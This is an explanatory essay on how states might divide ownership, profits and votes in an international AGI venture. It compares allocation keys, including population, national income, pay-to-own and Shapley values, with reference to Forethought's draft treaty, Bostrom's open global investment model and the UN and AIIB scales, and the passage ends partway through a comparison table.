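# How to divide ownership of a global AI venture fairly among states

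## What is shared and what an allocation key does

In a global AI venture, states would jointly own a project that builds advanced artificial intelligence and sells the use of it. Each state would hold a share of the equity, which would entitle it to the same fraction of the profit and perhaps to votes on how the project operates. The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so a larger share for India means a smaller one for another state, and the founders would need a rule for setting them. One such rule is an allocation key, which turns a measured quantity, such as population or national income, into a percentage for each state.

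No such venture exists, though several groups have sketched one. The most concrete sketch is probably Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's permission to train frontier models, the most advanced ones, outside it. The plan is unfinished, and Forethought does not currently intend to take it further (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

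Other proposals differ mainly in who would take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies, in Europe and elsewhere, that would pool computing power and talent to compete with the leaders in AI. Still others would leave development to corporations and encourage investors from many countries to buy shares in them.

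The closest thing to a working example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states and the European Commission launched on December 2, 2026. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), lists €800 million of private seed money over five years. Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on specialised AI chips, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. But EFAI is regional, and as a non-profit it will have no dividends for states to divide. It will also work alongside Europe's existing AI companies rather than replace them.

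Talks between the larger powers have so far concerned safety. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The same month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither initiative would give any state equity.

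### Why a state that stops would receive equity

Under Forethought's draft treaty, even countries that pay nothing would receive some of the profit, provided they do not train frontier models without permission and do not attack members. A state that agrees to give up independent frontier work is called a renouncing state. Forethought wants outsiders to gain from the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal the venture's models or cut corners on safety to catch up. It also says that sharing the profit would be fairer and would improve people's lives. Countries that refuse the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

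The strategic argument also appears in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A state races partly because it fears the consequences of losing. If the leaders credibly promise it part of the gains, it may do better to accept and invest less. Suppose a state thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth $1,000 billion, and racing costs $60 billion. Racing would earn it a net $40 billion on average, so it would do better to stop racing in return for a dependable share worth $50 billion. But if it sees only a 70 percent chance that the leaders will keep their word, the share is worth $35 billion to it, and racing looks better.

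Unlike a fixed yearly payment, equity rises and falls in value with the venture, so a shareholder that sabotages the project or starts a rival damages its own holding. But Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing technology brings a lagging state close enough to the front to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Sharing profits helps a lagging state catch up less directly than sharing technology does, but the state could still spend its dividends on chips.

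### How a key turns quantities into shares

Let *q* be the quantity that the members have agreed to measure, and let *n* be the number of members. The share *s* of state *i* is then

*sᵢ = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)*

A state's share is its own quantity divided by the total for all members. The table gives the quantity for each of three invented countries, with the resulting share in brackets. Alta is small and rich, Boria is larger and moderately well off, and Cassia is populous and poor.

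| Key | Alta | Boria | Cassia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 million (5%) | 80 million (20%) | 300 million (75%) | 400 million |
| National income | $1,500 billion (50%) | $1,200 billion (40%) | $300 billion (10%) | $3,000 billion |
| AI chips | 900,000 (90%) | 90,000 (9%) | 10,000 (1%) | 1 million |
| Equal shares for states | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (33.3%) | 3 |

Cassia is the same in every row, but its share ranges from 1 percent to 75 percent, depending almost entirely on which quantity the allocation key uses.

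Two properties of the formula matter in negotiations. First, only relative size counts. If every country's income doubles, no share changes, but if only Alta's income doubles, the shares of Boria and Cassia fall even though they are no poorer. Second, each country's share depends on which other countries belong. If a fourth country with 100 million people joins under the population key, it takes 20 percent and the others fall to 4, 16 and 60 percent. Each existing member loses a fifth of its share and will want to know whether the newcomer adds enough to the venture's value to make up for that loss.

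### Costs, profits and votes

Members of a venture have to settle who pays for it, who receives the profit and who makes the decisions. They can use a single key for all three, or a separate cost key, profit key and voting key. A rule that looks fair for one purpose can look unfair for another.

Suppose the three countries spend $100 billion on a venture that later returns $200 billion. If they divide the cost by population, Cassia owes $75 billion, a quarter of its national income, while Alta owes a third of one percent of its own. Dividing the cost by national income seems much fairer, because each country then pays 3.3 percent of its income. But if they also divide the $200 billion by national income, Alta collects $5,000 per inhabitant and Cassia $67. A population key looks more attractive for the returns, because it yields $500 per person in all three countries.

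The obvious compromise is to charge by income and pay out by population. The net results, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| Cost key and profit key | Alta | Boria | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by national income | +50 | +40 | +10 |
| Both by population | +5 | +20 | +75 |
| Cost by income, profit by population | −40 | 0 | +140 |

Each half of the compromise can reasonably be defended, but together they leave Alta $40 billion worse off than if it had not joined. Alta might still join for the sake of safety or out of generosity, but it would have no financial reason to. Negotiators therefore have to judge a cost key and a profit key together.

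Votes are a further complication because a country's influence is not proportional to its share of them. If the three countries have votes in proportion to national income and a decision needs more than half of the votes, Alta, with 50 percent, can block everything. Either Boria or Cassia can give Alta a majority, so Boria's 40 percent gives it no more influence than Cassia's 10 percent. If the members raise the threshold to two-thirds, Alta and Boria together decide everything and Cassia's votes never matter. If votes are instead proportional to population and a simple majority is enough, Cassia decides everything alone, including how to spend money that came mostly from the other two.

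Forethought's draft partly separates the three functions. Votes follow equity, of which the United States would hold 52 percent, but companies that buy equity would receive profit without votes. Countries outside the project that stop frontier training would receive profit without paying in, but only members would have influence over decisions. Voting members would decide, by a two-thirds majority, whether these countries still meet the conditions for payment, so the countries would depend on them for this income.

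### The reasons behind a key

An allocation key is only a formula, so a negotiator who defends one has to explain why the quantity it uses should affect each state's share, and people give several kinds of reasons.

Arguments from desert are based on what a party has done or contributed, such as providing money, training engineers or supplying data. Arguments from need are based on how badly off a party would be without the good, whatever it has contributed. Arguments from equality apply regardless of achievement or hardship, but someone must decide whether to treat states or people as equals. Alta and Cassia should each receive a third if states are equals, but Cassia should receive fifteen times as much as Alta if people are.

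A renouncing state can claim compensation for the loss of the AI industry that it will not build. A poor country might claim it because AI has taken away its existing trade. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode the advantage that many low- and middle-income countries now have in labour-intensive work.

Bargaining power belongs on the list because states use it, although whether it can make a division fair is disputed. Arguments from bargaining power appeal to the no-agreement outcome, which is what each party would get if the talks failed. Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility and picks several founding members because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain. It acknowledges that the resulting group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

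The same key can rest on more than one of these reasons, and it helps to know which, because the same facts can affect each reason differently. Alta might claim 90 percent under the chip key because it built the chips (desert), because it will stop using them for its own frontier models (compensation), or because it could race ahead alone (bargaining power). If Alta lacks the electricity to run half of the chips, it has still built them, but it gives up much less by agreeing to stop, and its threat to race is weaker if the other countries know about the shortage. A country that trains no frontier models but makes machines that every chip factory needs would get little from a compensation argument, because it has no AI programme to give up, but its bargaining position is very strong. Forethought's list of possible threats against the United States includes withholding such machines.

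The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is divided among a group of holders. It ranges from 0, when all hold the same amount, to nearly 1, when one holder among very many has everything. It equals the average gap between two holders picked at random, divided by twice the average holding.

How equal a division looks depends on whether it is compared across states or across people. Under the population key, the division among the three invented countries has a Gini coefficient of 0.47 across states and 0 across people, if each government distributes its money equally among its inhabitants. Equal shares for states give 0 across states and 0.47 across people. The national-income key gives 0.27 across states and 0.73 across people, so it looks fairly equal only when states are compared. Anyone who quotes a Gini coefficient for a proposed division should therefore say whether it compares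 states or people.

### How the motive for sharing affects the key

Governments and companies want to share the gains from AI for various reasons, which Dennis and colleagues group under inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims. They also distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Equity in a venture is a way of sharing the financial proceeds, but it also gives some control if it carries votes.

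For those who care chiefly about inclusive growth, the profit key matters most, and it should follow population or need. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17 percent of the targets for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are on course for 2030. Votes are secondary, provided that the money arrives.

One objection to benefit sharing in general is that it may be redundant because market competition already spreads cheap AI around the world. This objection is weaker against equity than against subsidised access, because low prices benefit users but any remaining profit still goes to the owners. That profit could be very large if the venture has a monopoly, which Forethought hopes for at least in the short term.

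A government motivated by self-determination worries that most countries will come to rely on foreign AI for essential functions while having little influence over how it develops. In a summary that shares the GovAI report's title, Clare, Manning and Dennis observe that financial proceeds give recipients the most flexibility but may not address this concern. Self-determination also conflicts directly with renunciation. The full report gives a ban on developing competing models as an example of a condition that could undermine a recipient's independence, and a renouncing state would accept more or less that condition. If the leaders later broke their promise, the renouncing state could end up more exposed than before. A government motivated by self-determination will care more about the voting key than the profit key, and may prefer equal votes for states to a large dividend.

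The geopolitical motive includes persuading countries to adopt safety standards, slowing a race and winning allies. A share given for these purposes is an inducement, so it should go to countries whose behaviour it would change. That favours a key based on the capability a country gives up, or simply on its bargaining power. It might be worth giving Boria, which has 90,000 chips, a share to stop racing. Cassia, with 10,000, would probably have stayed out of the race anyway, so on this reasoning it would get very little despite its 300 million people.

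Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that the geopolitical motive already dominates decisions and equitable distribution barely influences them. They say competition between the United States and China pushes other countries to choose a side and a supplier. They also object to the vocabulary, because "sharing" may mirror dependency and "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. If poorer countries helped to produce the profits through their data or labour, a payment to them settles a debt, and the allocation key should measure what they contributed or lost as well as how poor they are.

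## Shares in proportion to money paid in

If shares should reflect contributions, money is the easiest contribution to count. Under a pay-to-own key, a state that supplies 12 percent of the capital owns 12 percent of the venture. Forethought would apply this rule to the founding members of its proposed venture, who would invest in proportion to their equity. Intelsat used a version of the same rule.

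Each member's share of the profits equals its share of the costs, so every member earns the same return on each dollar. This avoids the subsidies between members that arose when Alta, Boria and Cassia split costs by income and profits by population.

In a stock market, a buyer's share depends on the price as well as the sum paid. If a company's labs, staff and models are already worth $300 billion and a state puts in $100 billion of new money, the state owns a quarter, even if that is most of the cash the company has ever raised. The earlier owners get credit for what they built, which they would not get if shares strictly followed money paid in.

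### The case for selling shares

One reason to reward investors is that they can lose everything. Suppose a venture costs $100 billion, has a one-in-four chance of earning $600 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. On average it returns $150 billion, so it is worth funding. If it succeeds, the investors collect six times their money, and people who paid nothing may well ask for a large part of it. But if the founders had promised those people half the earnings from the start, the investors could have expected an average return of only $75 billion on their $100 billion, and they would not have invested.

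With the same numbers, investors break even on average if they receive two-thirds of the earnings, so the founders could promise almost a third to others and still raise the money. In practice the margin is smaller, because investors dislike risk and have other uses for their capital. Still, the need to reward risk only justifies paying investors enough to take part, which may be less than the whole profit.

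A sale also does not require states to agree on a theory of justice, such as whether need, population or past contributions should count. The buyer only has to think the share is worth more than the price, and the seller that it is worth less. But somebody must own the venture before selling it, and a sale does not settle who that should be. A renouncing state also has less choice than an ordinary buyer, because it cannot build its own frontier AI if it finds the price too high.

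The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that investors will pay more for a share that no government can easily take away, and that established property law protects them better than a new international body would. In a later version of the paper, he gives reasons for distrusting agreements with the United States. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue their countries' atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later statute, which leaves foreign partners with no remedy in American courts. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue.

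Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including laws that have let American governments freeze or seize foreign assets during security crises. A Chinese state fund would be most likely to have its stake frozen or seized when relations with the United States were at their worst, which is also when the stake would be most useful in giving China a reason not to race.

The argument from property law supports organising the venture as a company, however the shares are divided. If the founders gave Cassia 5 percent of the stock for free, Cassia would own it as fully as if it had paid. Selling the stock, unlike giving it away, raises capital, and Bostrom lists not needing government funding as an advantage of his model.

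### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. His main example is a single listed company in the United States. Governments could help it gain a large lead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust rules. He would encourage even rival powers to buy shares, perhaps with a cap of about 20 percent for any one country. Wide ownership would weaken the motive to race and give influential people in many countries a reason to oppose the company's seizure.

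All shares would carry a claim on profit, but they could be divided into classes A, B and C, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could allot class C to its founders. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration. The table applies them to an invented company with 1,000 shares.

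| Class | Number of shares | Votes per share | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

A country that bought 200 class A shares would reach the 20 percent limit. It would receive a fifth of the profit but only 1.7 percent of the votes, which is a bad deal for a government that cares mainly about self-determination. The limit also doesn't directly help poor countries, since five rich ones could together own the whole company.

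Taxes would also make a country's share of the profit differ from its share of the equity. Suppose the company earns $100 billion, its host country takes 20 percent in tax, and the host's residents own half the shares. The host country receives $60 billion, made up of $20 billion in tax and $40 billion through its residents' shares, while a foreign country with 10 percent of the shares receives $8 billion. Bostrom accepts that this gives other countries a reason to prefer a body like Intelsat, where they would have a better chance of favourable tax treatment.

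### The comparison of Gini coefficients

Bostrom compares Gini coefficients across the world's people to show that his model is fairer than American nationalisation. If the United States alone owned the project and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, which is slightly less unequal.

The figure of 0.96 follows from the fact that Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's population. Give each American one unit of ownership and everyone else none, so that the average holding is 0.042. If we pick two people at random, the gap between their holdings is 1 when exactly one of them is American and 0 otherwise. The chance of picking exactly one American is 2 × 0.042 × 0.958, which is also the average gap. Dividing by twice the average holding gives the Gini coefficient:

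*G = (2 × 0.042 × 0.958) / (2 × 0.042) = 0.958*

The population share of the owners cancels out, and what remains is the fraction of humanity that owns nothing.

The estimate for stocks is much rougher because standard databases do not measure how unequally stocks are owned. Bostrom starts from a 2022 figure of 0.889 for all wealth and adjusts it upwards because stocks are more concentrated than wealth overall. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of public equities but only about 35 percent of total wealth. He must also assume that people would hold the AI company's shares in much the same way as other stocks. If founders and early backers kept large blocks, ownership would be more unequal than he estimates. However, he expects taxes on profits and dividends to spread the gains more widely, and competition between several AI companies to pass some of them on to customers.

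Other arrangements can easily match a difference of about 0.05. Any project whose owners had equal stakes and made up more than a tenth of humanity would score below 0.90. India has almost 18 percent of the world's people, so a project that India alone owned would score about 0.82, but hardly anyone would call that fairer than open investment. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9 percent of the world's people, so a project that their inhabitants owned equally would score about 0.91, the same as the stock market.

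Bostrom calculates no coefficient for a project that many states own jointly, for one run by the United Nations, or for a company that sells most of its stock and gives the rest away. He says that a project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, could be more equitable than an American one. Dividing shares by population, as in the earlier example, can reduce the coefficient to 0. His figures therefore support selling shares abroad over keeping the project American, but his case against other international arrangements depends on feasibility.

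### Whether investors deserve their shares or are merely entitled to them

Someone who defends an investor's share may mean that the investor deserves it, or that they acquired it legitimately and so nobody may take it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* illustrates the difference with a grandfather who leaves his fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor one who was always kind to him. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but the kind one may deserve it more.

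Modern discussions of desert often start from Joel Feinberg's essay *Justice and Personal Desert* (1970). Someone who deserves something deserves it on some basis, as a student deserves a high grade for good work. Feinberg held that this basis must be a fact about the person who deserves. For an investor, it could be the sum invested, the sacrifice involved or the difference the money made, and each would give a different set of shares.

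The idea that people who contribute more should receive more has wide appeal. In *In Defence of Desert*, the political theorist David Miller describes experiments in which people divided money among participants who had completed various tasks. They strongly tended to give more to those who had performed better, although some who had performed better themselves claimed less out of politeness. The experiments support rewarding performance at a task, but it is less clear that handing over money one already has is a performance of that kind.

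The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes desert based on effort from desert based on performance. Suppose the states Alta and Cassia each invest $10 billion, which is 0.7 percent of Alta's national income and 3.3 percent of Cassia's. They deserve equal shares if desert depends on what the money achieves, but Cassia deserves about five times as much as Alta if it depends on sacrifice. Dividing shares in proportion to money paid in can therefore be justified only by performance, which assumes that a dollar's effect matters and the sacrifice behind it does not.

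Many philosophers also hold that people can deserve something only on the basis of what they are responsible for. Norway can invest heavily because it found oil under the North Sea, but Norwegians are not responsible for the oil being there. John Rawls went further and denied that people deserve even their talents or their starting place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples to the responsibility requirement, such as restaurant customers who deserve compensation for food poisoning they did nothing to cause. But these counterexamples concern victims of harm, so they would support a claim by a country that AI had impoverished more than a claim by a country rich enough to invest.

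Investors can still have a claim to payment if desert is rejected. In *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, Miller explains that both philosophers rejected desert, for reasons he finds unclear, but replaced it with something similar. Henry Sidgwick substituted an incentive principle, which would pay investors whatever it takes to attract their money. Rawls substituted legitimate entitlement, which would pay them what they had come to expect under the rules. Founders who are still choosing the rules cannot use Rawls's principle to decide which key to adopt, because it only requires them to keep their promises afterwards.

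Robert Nozick's theory of entitlement, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), does not depend on merit. It holds that a person is entitled to a holding if they acquired it without wronging anyone, or received it by voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. Where past injustice has shaped present holdings, a remedy is owed. Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each gladly pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, leaving Chamberlain $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money, Nozick saw no injustice in the result, however unequal. He argued that preserving an equal pattern would mean constantly interfering with free choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* gives the general libertarian objection that pursuing such patterns conflicts with liberty or self-ownership.

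Nozick's entitlement theory accommodates luck more easily than a theory based on desert, since a lucky investor has wronged nobody. But it fits private investors better than states. Governments buy equity largely with taxes, and Nozick thought that taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour. A venture that outlaws its competitors also falls short of free exchange. And if a country owes part of its wealth to conquest or colonial extraction, Nozick's theory requires a remedy before the country can justly buy anything with that wealth.

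### The price of entry

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If a venture raised that sum by selling all its equity, 1 percent would cost $10 billion. Under Forethought's plan, a country must provide more than 1 percent of the investment to get a seat on the board of governors, which would exclude many poor countries.

If the three invented countries bought stakes in proportion to their populations, Alta would pay $50 billion for 5 percent, or about twelve days of its national income. Cassia would pay $750 billion for 75 percent, or two and a half years of its national income. Cassia could borrow to buy a smaller stake, but it would still owe the money if the venture failed. A rich country can absorb that loss much more easily, so poor countries may stay out of an investment that is good on average. The founders could help by accepting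 payment out of future dividends.

The fraction of a venture that a contribution buys also depends on when it is made. In a reply to Bostrom, the computer scientist Wei Dai recalls declining to invest in the AI company Anthropic when its first funding round valued it at $1 billion. By August 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion. A dollar in the first round bought 170 times as large a fraction of the company as a dollar would buy in the later one. This difference partly rewards early risk and good judgement, but it also benefits people who happened to be invited to invest.

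Differences in starting shares could also last a very long time. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that after AGI, work and entrepreneurship will no longer improve anyone's relative wealth. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes will grow at about the same rate. A country that starts with a tenth of another's stake will then still have about a tenth as much, however rich both become.

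Bostrom suggests that if AI lets humanity settle other galaxies, even a tiny share could meet almost any material want, and a single generous owner could provide for everyone. The formula for dividing shares would then matter much less. But he does not rely on this, partly because people also care about their position relative to others, and partly because such a distant prospect may not reassure governments now.

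### Money is only one contribution

Besides money, a venture needs engineers, chips, electricity and the machines that make chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that members could contribute funding, computing power, data or talent and receive access and licensing rights to match. It does not explain how to put a dollar value on an engineer or a data centre.

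The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 that can do this. It starts from what each possible group of members could earn without the others. Suppose A has AI labs, B has chip-making machines and C has cash. After any cash that members put in has been repaid, A alone could make a profit of $20 billion, A and B together $80 billion, A and C together $40 billion, and all three $100 billion. Every other group would make nothing.

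A member's Shapley value is the increase in profit when it joins the venture, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three members can join in six orders. If the order is A, B, C, then A adds 20, B adds 60 and C adds 20.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
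| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **30** | **10** |

Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole profit. Members that would add the same amount to every group receive equal shares. A member that adds nothing to any group receives nothing. If the same members run two ventures, each member's share of the combined profit is the sum of its shares from the two.

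If C supplied half the cash and A and B a quarter each, shares strictly proportional to money paid in would give C 50 and A and B 25 each. A and B could earn 80 together without C, so they would do better to leave. Under the Shapley shares they receive 90 together, and no member or pair can gain by leaving. C receives only 10 because its cash adds at most 20. A negotiated share price would protect A and B in much the same way, since they would refuse to sell half the venture for such a small contribution.

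The method has its own problems. Nobody can observe what the smaller groups would have earned, so members will argue about it. If A and B persuade the others that they could earn 95 without C, C's share falls from 10 to 5. Shares also depend heavily on scarcity. Suppose a second investor, D, could supply the same cash as C, and the venture needed only one of them. C's share would fall from 10 to 3.3, D would also get 3.3, and A's share would rise to 63.3, although A and C would be offering the same as before.

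That is awkward for anyone who reads the Shapley value as a measure of desert, because Feinberg requires the basis of desert to be a fact about the person who deserves. They could reply that economic desert is partly comparative. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) that economic desert is more holistic than moral desert or the desert of punishment. Even so, the method assumes that A owns its labs and everything in them, including what it learned from other people's data and research.

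### Objections from Bostrom's readers

Several replies to Bostrom's paper concern the people who already own AI companies. Wei Dai objects that the model would give enormous wealth or influence to founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, made a catastrophe more likely. Another reader would accept the model only if it greatly diluted these owners' holdings and companies put most of the investment into safety research. Bostrom answers that the owners acted under existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He says governments could still tax those gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the top rate on gains above $1 trillion. He rules out rates close to 100 percent because they would amount to confiscation.

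A further objection is that the people who run a company can take more than their shares entitle them to, for instance by building a superintelligence that favours them over the other shareholders. Bostrom replies that government officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think that companies are worse. He adds that both the company and its host government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a government project only the government would.

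Other critics doubt that the necessary property rights exist. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, they point to China's controls on foreign investment and question whether even the United States can make credible promises. Bostrom responds that weak property rights make the model less likely to come about, but not less desirable. He also takes strong demand for American bonds as a sign that investors still trust the country's financial commitments.

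One reader rejects the whole project because most people do not want superintelligence and have not consented to the danger. Bostrom says his model is for people choosing how to develop AGI, not for those who want to stop it. But the objection also matters for dividing the profit, because a shareholder can lose only the money it paid in, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who own no shares. If bearing risk earns a share, those people have a claim to one too.

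Bostrom answers the complaint that poor people would have very little influence by asking "compared to what?" He thinks that they would have even less under an American government project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. A United Nations project might include them more fully, but the countries and companies that now hold power have little reason to pay for one, and it could take years to set up.

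This is a good answer to someone who proposes an ideal world body with no plan for creating it, but it is weaker against modest changes to his own model. Forethought's plan has an American majority and still reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing. If the American government and private investors would accept a reserve of that size, then selling every share is not the fairest realistic option.

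## Shares in proportion to national income

When states buy their shares, poor countries may end up owning very little. The founders could instead set each state's share in proportion to its national income. The United Nations charges its members in roughly this way, but it is less clear that ownership and profit should also depend on income.

### The ability-to-pay principle

The usual reason for charging contributors by income is to make their sacrifices equal. A $500 bill barely affects a millionaire but would ruin someone who earns $1,000 a year, so richer contributors have to pay more to make the same sacrifice.

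How much more richer people should pay depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as income rises. Average income is $75,000 in Alta, $15,000 in Boria and $1,000 in Cassia. Suppose an extra dollar does a person half as much good each time their income doubles. If a person with income *y* pays *t*, their sacrifice is then log *y* − log(*y* − *t*), which depends only on the percentage of income they pay. For equal sacrifice, everyone should pay the same percentage, so a payment of $10 in Cassia matches one of $750 in Alta.

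If each doubling of income instead cuts the value of a dollar to a quarter, the sacrifice is 1/(*y* − *t*) − 1/*y*. Taking 1 percent of income in Cassia is then as large a sacrifice as taking 13 percent in Boria or 43 percent in Alta. Nobody knows how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises, but under either assumption richer people pay more dollars.

A country can have a large economy and still be poor. Cassia's national income is a fifth of Alta's, but its income per person is a seventy-fifth of Alta's. A formula based only on national income would overestimate what Cassia can afford.

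### The United Nations scale of assessments

The United Nations deals with this problem in the scale it uses to divide its regular budget among its members. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027, broadly according to capacity to pay. The calculation has four main steps.

1. Statisticians estimate each country's gross national income, which is GDP plus what residents earn abroad minus what foreigners earn in the country. They use averages over three and six years and normally convert them at market exchange rates.
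2. They reduce the figure for indebted countries below an income threshold. The deduction is 12.5 percent of the country's debt, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure*.
3. They reduce it again for countries whose income per person is below the world average. The reduction is 80 percent of the shortfall, so a country 50 percent below the average has 40 percent of its income disregarded. Richer members make up the difference.
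4. They apply limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each, and nobody pays more than 22 percent.

The third step makes a large difference to a country like Cassia, which would pay about 3 percent of a joint budget instead of 10. Average income per person across the three invented countries is $7,500. Cassia's is 87 percent lower, so the formula would disregard 69 percent of its national income. Alta would pay about 54 percent of the budget and Boria about 43.

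Under the UN's current scale for sharing its regular budget, the United States pays the maximum of 22 percent, China pays 20.004 percent and Bangladesh pays 0.010 percent. With a budget of $3.45 billion in 2026, these shares come to about $759 million, $690 million and $345,000. The General Assembly adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

### Why a fair bill can make an unfair dividend

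If an AI venture used this scale to divide $1 trillion of profit, the United States would receive $220 billion, or more than $600 per American. Bangladesh would receive $100 million, or less than 60 cents per person. The allowances for debt and poverty, which reduce poor countries' bills, would also reduce their share of the profit. Only the 22 percent ceiling would help them, by limiting the American share.

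The ability-to-pay principle justifies larger contributions from rich states on the grounds that each dollar matters less to them. But then they also gain less from each dollar of profit, so the same premise favours giving the profit to poorer states.

A defender of ownership by income could reply that dividing returns by income equalizes benefits, just as dividing costs by income equalizes sacrifices. In the earlier example of a venture that doubled its members' money, dividing both by national income would raise everyone's income by 3.3 percent. On the first assumption about the value of money, people in all three countries would gain equally in welfare, though the gain would be $2,500 per person in Alta and $33 in Cassia.

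I think few people would find equal benefit as attractive as equal sacrifice once they saw that it gives the most to people who gain least from each dollar. Equal sacrifice takes the most from those same people, because they lose least by paying. On the second assumption, average income in Alta would have to nearly quadruple to do as much good as a 1 percent rise in Cassia.

A larger share of the bill for UN peacekeepers is a burden because the state gets no money back, but a state that pays for half of a profitable venture and owns half of it has made a good investment. If investors expect a venture to make money, an income key that assigns the largest payments to the richest states mainly gives them the right to invest the most.

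### How the UN and the AIIB connect payment to power

Members of the UN General Assembly contribute according to their capacity to pay, but each has one vote. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, explains that the Assembly usually adopts its budget by consensus and that a contested vote needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. In principle, the 129 members that pay the least could pass a budget on their own, although together they contribute less than 2 percent of it.

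Large contributors have long objected to this. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*, it limited American payments to 20 percent of the UN budget unless members received budget votes in proportion to their contributions. Weighted voting would have required a change to the UN Charter, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations* called virtually impossible. According to WebMemo (2008), members settled in 1986 on consensus budgeting, which gave the large contributors more influence without more votes.

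The United States stopped paying its UN contributions altogether in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). By September 30, 2026, it owed $4.26 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping, as Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reports. Equal voting is only one cause. Congress has capped peacekeeping payments at 25 percent since 1994, below the current American rate of 26.15 percent, and the Trump administration is leaving more than 30 UN bodies. Still, a venture that billed one state for a fifth of its costs would face a similar shortfall if that state stopped paying.

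The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a Beijing-based lender that began with 57 prospective founding members, ties members' financial contributions and votes to their shares of capital. The *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) names GDP as the basic measure for dividing those shares. The negotiators allotted about three-quarters of the capital to regional members and the rest to non-regional members, and used GDP to guide the division within each group.

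The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) lets the bank's governors decide each year how much net income, if any, to distribute to members in proportion to their shares. Each share carries a vote, but the treaty spreads 12 percent of all votes equally among members and gives each founder 600 extra votes. The table compares the current UN scale with the AIIB's founding allocation. The AIIB percentages for China and India come from Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*, and those for Bangladesh follow from the treaty's formula.

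| Country | UN dues | UN votes | AIIB capital and any profit | AIIB votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
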